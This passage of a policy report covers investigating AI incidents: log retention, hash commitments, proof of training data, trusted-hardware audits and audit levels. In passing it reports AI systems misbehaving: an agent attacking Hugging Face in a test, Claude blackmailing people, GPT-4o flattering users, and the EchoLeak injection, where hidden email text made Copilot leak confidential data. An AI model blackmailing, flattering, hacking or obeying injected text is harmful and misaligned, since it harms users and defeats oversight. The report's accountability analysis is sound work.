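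Privacy is a strong objection to sharing evidence with investigators in some cases and a weak one in others. An inquiry into the flattering GPT-4o update would involve millions of people's conversations, some of them about their health or marriages, so an investigator should at least remove names. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and most of their transcripts probably contain nothing about OpenAI's users. A company that withheld those transcripts to protect users' privacy would need to explain which users sharing them would affect.

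Security is a more serious problem for outsiders who keep copies of the evidence. In its *Updates*, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a government office holding the weights of an unreleased model would attract more skilled attackers. Investigators can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, and there are technical ways to prove some facts without handing over the data.

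Few people can do this work, and the companies employ many of them. The NTSB did not need every skill in-house. It had a Federal Aviation Administration laboratory run blood tests, used Volvo's simulation, and watched as Tempe police measured how far away a driver could have seen Herzberg. An AI agency could also borrow specialists, if people accept them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. In a letter, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate to make audits mandatory because companies control how much they disclose voluntarily (ARI, 2026). A mandatory system would need more auditors and a standard for deciding who is independent enough to be one.

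The hardest objection to answer is that companies will disclose less if their admissions become evidence in lawsuits. No law required Anthropic to publish its mistake with the chain of thought, the incident it missed, or its doubts about its own July report. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy plan a bill that would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents commit hacking incidents, and a company facing prosecution has good reason to say as little as possible.

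The NTSB separates the search for causes from the assignment of blame. Federal law bars anyone from using its accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Victims can still sue, but they need other evidence. Congress could apply the same rule to an investigator of AI incidents and leave penalties to prosecutors and courts. It would also need a penalty for withholding facts from the investigator, because Cruise's staff left out the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian, even though no one had sued them yet.

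## Proposals for preserving and proving evidence without publishing it

A subpoena is of little use if the company has already deleted the records, and an inspector who gets them has to know that nobody edited them after the incident. Several proposals address both problems without making the company's secrets public.

### What to keep

Ezell and colleagues describe what an investigator needs after an incident with an AI agent. Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the code that connects the model to its tools, with timestamps and version numbers. System documentation should include a change log for each new version of the model, describing the data, feedback and training methods used to produce it. Tool records should show what the agent tried to do, the tool's state before and after, and any errors.

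One example is EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public notices described the flaw, but they don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for its user's request or recognized it as malicious and obeyed anyway. Copilot's reasoning text might help distinguish the two, and the change log for its defenses would show what Microsoft's fix changed.

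Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep complete logs for a default period, extend that period when someone needs to investigate, and keep logs longer when agents do risky work such as helping with financial decisions. They recommend practices like Anthropic's 30-day default, but 30 days seems too short. OpenAI published a cause about five months after noticing the goblins, and in August Anthropic could find its January 2026 break-in only because it still had the test transcripts.

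Explaining learned behavior takes more than logs, so a company should also keep checkpoints from before and after each stage of training, the reward settings, the answers that the reward scored, and full evaluation results. It would make sense to keep them for as long as the company serves the model or any later model trained on its answers. The checkpoints are cheap to store. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so at $20 per terabyte a month, ten checkpoints would cost $400 a month. Checkpoints from which training can resume are several times larger, but storing them is still cheap compared with the training run.

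Good records help verify every kind of causal claim, and companies already keep some of them. The main objection is privacy, though this hardly applies to reward settings or test results. For logs, Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted versions in incident reports and reserving the complete ones for investigators. A harder problem is that, without a legal requirement, each company decides for itself what to keep.

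### Committing to records before an incident

A company can use a hash function to prove that it has not changed a record, while keeping the record private. The function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

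Suppose a company commits to four records on the day it releases a chatbot. The hashes below are invented and have only four characters, while those from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

| Record | Hash |
|---|---|
| Reward settings (weight on thumbs-up ratings: 0.15) | 3f9a |
| System prompt history | b07c |
| Evaluation results | 51e8 |
| List of training data | c4d2 |

The company joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair: 3f9a and b07c give 88a1, and 51e8 and c4d2 give 0d6f. It then hashes those two results together to get e73b, which it publishes with the date.

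Six weeks later the chatbot starts flattering people, and the company says that thumbs-up ratings had a weight of only 0.15. The inspector asks for the reward settings file and the hashes b07c and 0d6f, but doesn't need to see the other three records. She hashes the file and gets 3f9a, combines that with b07c to get 88a1, and combines that with 0d6f to get e73b, which matches the earlier hash. If someone had changed the weight from 0.30 to 0.15 after the incident, her calculation would have produced a different hash. With a million records, she would need only about 20 hashes from the company, one for each round of pairing.

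Anyone who sees the hash of a very short record could guess its contents, for example by trying every weight from 0.00 to 1.00. The company should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that developers build such a tree of hashes from their training data and procedure, then sign the final hash. The incident reports from Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI do not appear to have relied on any hash published in advance.

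A match proves that nobody has altered the record since the company published the hash, but not that the record was true or complete at the time. The company might have written down 0.15 when the training run used 0.30, or left something out. The old instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts were never in its public prompt files, so a hash of those files would have matched, and an inspector would have learned nothing about the cause. A company could also publish hashes of several different versions of its records and later reveal the most convenient version, unless a rule allowed only one hash per release.

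Committing on release day partly answers this objection, because the company doesn't yet know which failure it will have to explain and so doesn't know which record to falsify. A false entry may also contradict other records the company has committed to, such as the training code or the scores. Commitments help most with claims about timing, such as whether OpenAI had removed the Nerdy reward before it trained GPT-5.5.

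### Proving what a model was trained on

To check that a record was true when the company made it, an inspector has to connect the record to the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this problem "proof of training data" and proposes a set of tests for it.

In one proposed scheme, the developer hashes its dataset before training and uses the hash to set the random seed, which determines the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't easily find a more innocent-looking dataset that would lead to the same model. After training, the developer gives the inspector the data, the code and the checkpoints.

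The inspector checks whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the examples it was just trained on, since memorization of an example is strongest right after training on it. She also looks for jumps in the weights, reruns a few suspicious stretches of training, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Checking the model's memory of 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. The tests exposed made-up checkpoints and a record spliced together from two training runs. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to the data for one stretch of training, the memory test missed it, but the weights had moved suspiciously far, and retraining that stretch revealed the difference. A modest amount of extra data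 in a few stretches would still escape detection.

Proof of training data would help inspectors check claims about pretraining, such as Anthropic's claim that text about evil AI led Claude to blackmail people. An inspector could confirm that she had been shown the real dataset and then count the relevant stories, but the count wouldn't show whether the stories caused the blackmail.

The scheme doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its answers during the run, so nobody can hash them in advance. This is a serious limitation, since OpenAI blamed reward signals for both the flattery and the goblins. A developer could at least hash each batch of answers and scores as the run produces them, so that nobody could rewrite them later without being detected.

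Another objection is that the inspector has to see the weights and the data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that keeps the weights hidden from a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model. The company hashes the model's state at regular intervals. Afterwards, the customer picks blocks of the computation at random, and a protected part of a processor on the company's side recomputes them and reports only whether they match.

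On models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, this added 11% to 36% to the training time. It also takes a lot of storage. At the lowest figure for the larger model, 179 gigabytes per 2,048 examples, a dataset of 100,000 examples would need about 8.7 terabytes. If tampering affects *k* blocks and the customer checks a share *π* of them, then

chance of catching it ≈ 1 − (1 − *π*)ᵏ.

Checking 10% of the blocks would catch tampering spread over 22 blocks about 90% of the time, but tampering confined to one block only 10% of the time. The method also takes the original model as given, so it can't show how the company pretrained that model.

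### Audits in trusted hardware

The protected part of the processor is an example of trusted hardware. It encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's operator can't read it, and it signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which software it has loaded.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to test a model without showing the auditor the weights or the company the questions. Both sides check the attestation, then the company sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. The machine runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, along with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

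This would suit claims about instructions, safeguards, or what a model believed. xAI could load the version of Grok it was using in July 2025, along with the threads that triggered the antisemitic replies, and run them with and without the three lines of instructions it blamed. The public would learn only how often the model gave antisemitic replies in each case. The model's hash would have to match one xAI had published at release. Otherwise xAI could load a better-behaved version.

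The cost has fallen quickly. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. That is about 48 times as much. (The abstract gives 21.7 times, but by the paper's own prices that is the cost without the protection.)

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, trained GPT-2 and fine-tuned models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters on a protected Nvidia H100, keeping a signed record of the inputs and outputs. Making the record added at most 6% to training time and 2.3% to fine-tuning time, on top of any slowdown from the protection itself. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured that slowdown on a machine with eight newer B200 chips. It was 1% to 3% for running well-configured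 models, one of them with 229 billion parameters, and 10% to 13% for training models with about 40 billion. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, and did not test whether the protection was secure.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that leading companies train on hundreds or thousands of chips. Its statement that the protection can't yet cover several GPUs together is out of date, but all of these tests used a single machine. For now, trusted hardware is realistic for testing a finished model or fine-tuning a smaller one, but not for proving how a company pretrained a leading model.

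The main objection is that attackers can compromise the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that place a small device between a computer's memory modules and their sockets to extract secrets. An attacker with a stolen signing key can run a job on unprotected hardware and still produce a valid attestation. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for a robust fix in the chips unrealistic.

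The usual reply is that these attacks require physical access to the machine. That should reassure a company renting a cloud server, but it should reassure an inspector much less, because the company under inspection may own the machine. A data center that the company doesn't control would be a better place for the audit. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, though a flaw in any one of them could then leak the model.

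*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out audits of this kind on H100 chips, using software from OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. So far the trials have used only small systems that Anthropic does not offer to customers.

### Mathematical proofs in place of trusted chips

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, and nobody has to trust a chip maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced an answer, proofs that a company carried out each training step correctly, and proofs that the training had some property.

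Proving every training step is far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each step for an image-recognition network. At that speed, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months to prove.

Liang and colleagues instead have the company prove how a finished checkpoint scores on a test. The company commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test passages, so it can't tune the model to the test. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check, although the researchers timed these operations separately and not as one complete proof.

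OpenAI could use such a method to prove how much more likely the flattering version of GPT-4o was to give a sycophantic answer than the previous version. Like any test of the finished model, the proof would not establish what caused the difference.

### Graded levels of audit

Technical proofs resolve narrow questions, and someone still has to choose those questions. Brundage and colleagues propose regular outside audits of leading AI companies at four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels concern safety and security claims in general, and the last column of the table applies them to incident reports.

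| Level | What the auditor gets | Causal claims the auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, usually weeks | API access to several checkpoints, their reasoning text, and safety filters that the auditor can switch off | An instruction or a missing filter caused the behavior, or the behavior first appeared between two checkpoints |
| AAL-2, months | Also samples of training and test logs, some training data, information on past incidents, and staff interviews | A reward favored the behavior, or a test missed it, if the samples cover the relevant period |
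| AAL-3, years | Also the weights, the training data, detailed logs, and authority to examine anything | The suspected data or reward was present, and the company did not overlook an obvious rival cause |
| AAL-4, continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The same claims, even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor |

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they wrote that auditors had carried out early AAL-1 pilots. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. They recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

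Their list of methods does not include retraining a model without the suspected cause, but METR's proposal does. Even an AAL-4 auditor would therefore need extra computing time, and the company's permission to use it, to find out whether stories about evil AI made Claude blackmail people.

An audit can also reach the wrong conclusion about a failure if it examines a different system from the one that failed. An auditor who tested Claude only through the API in spring 2026 would have missed the bug that made Claude Code forgetful. AAL-2 reduces this risk by requiring the auditor to confirm that the systems examined are the ones people are using. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes in ways that matter.

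The most obvious objection is that a company will choose and pay a friendly auditor. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They would require someone else to pay the auditor only at AAL-3 and above, so the company could still pay at the two lower levels, which are closest to practical use. Several of the proposal's many authors also work for organizations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more audits.

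Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company. This would work well with published hashes. If a company had published a hash of its reward settings file at release and then refused to open the file after an incident, the auditor could name the withheld record, and the company could not claim that the file had never existed.
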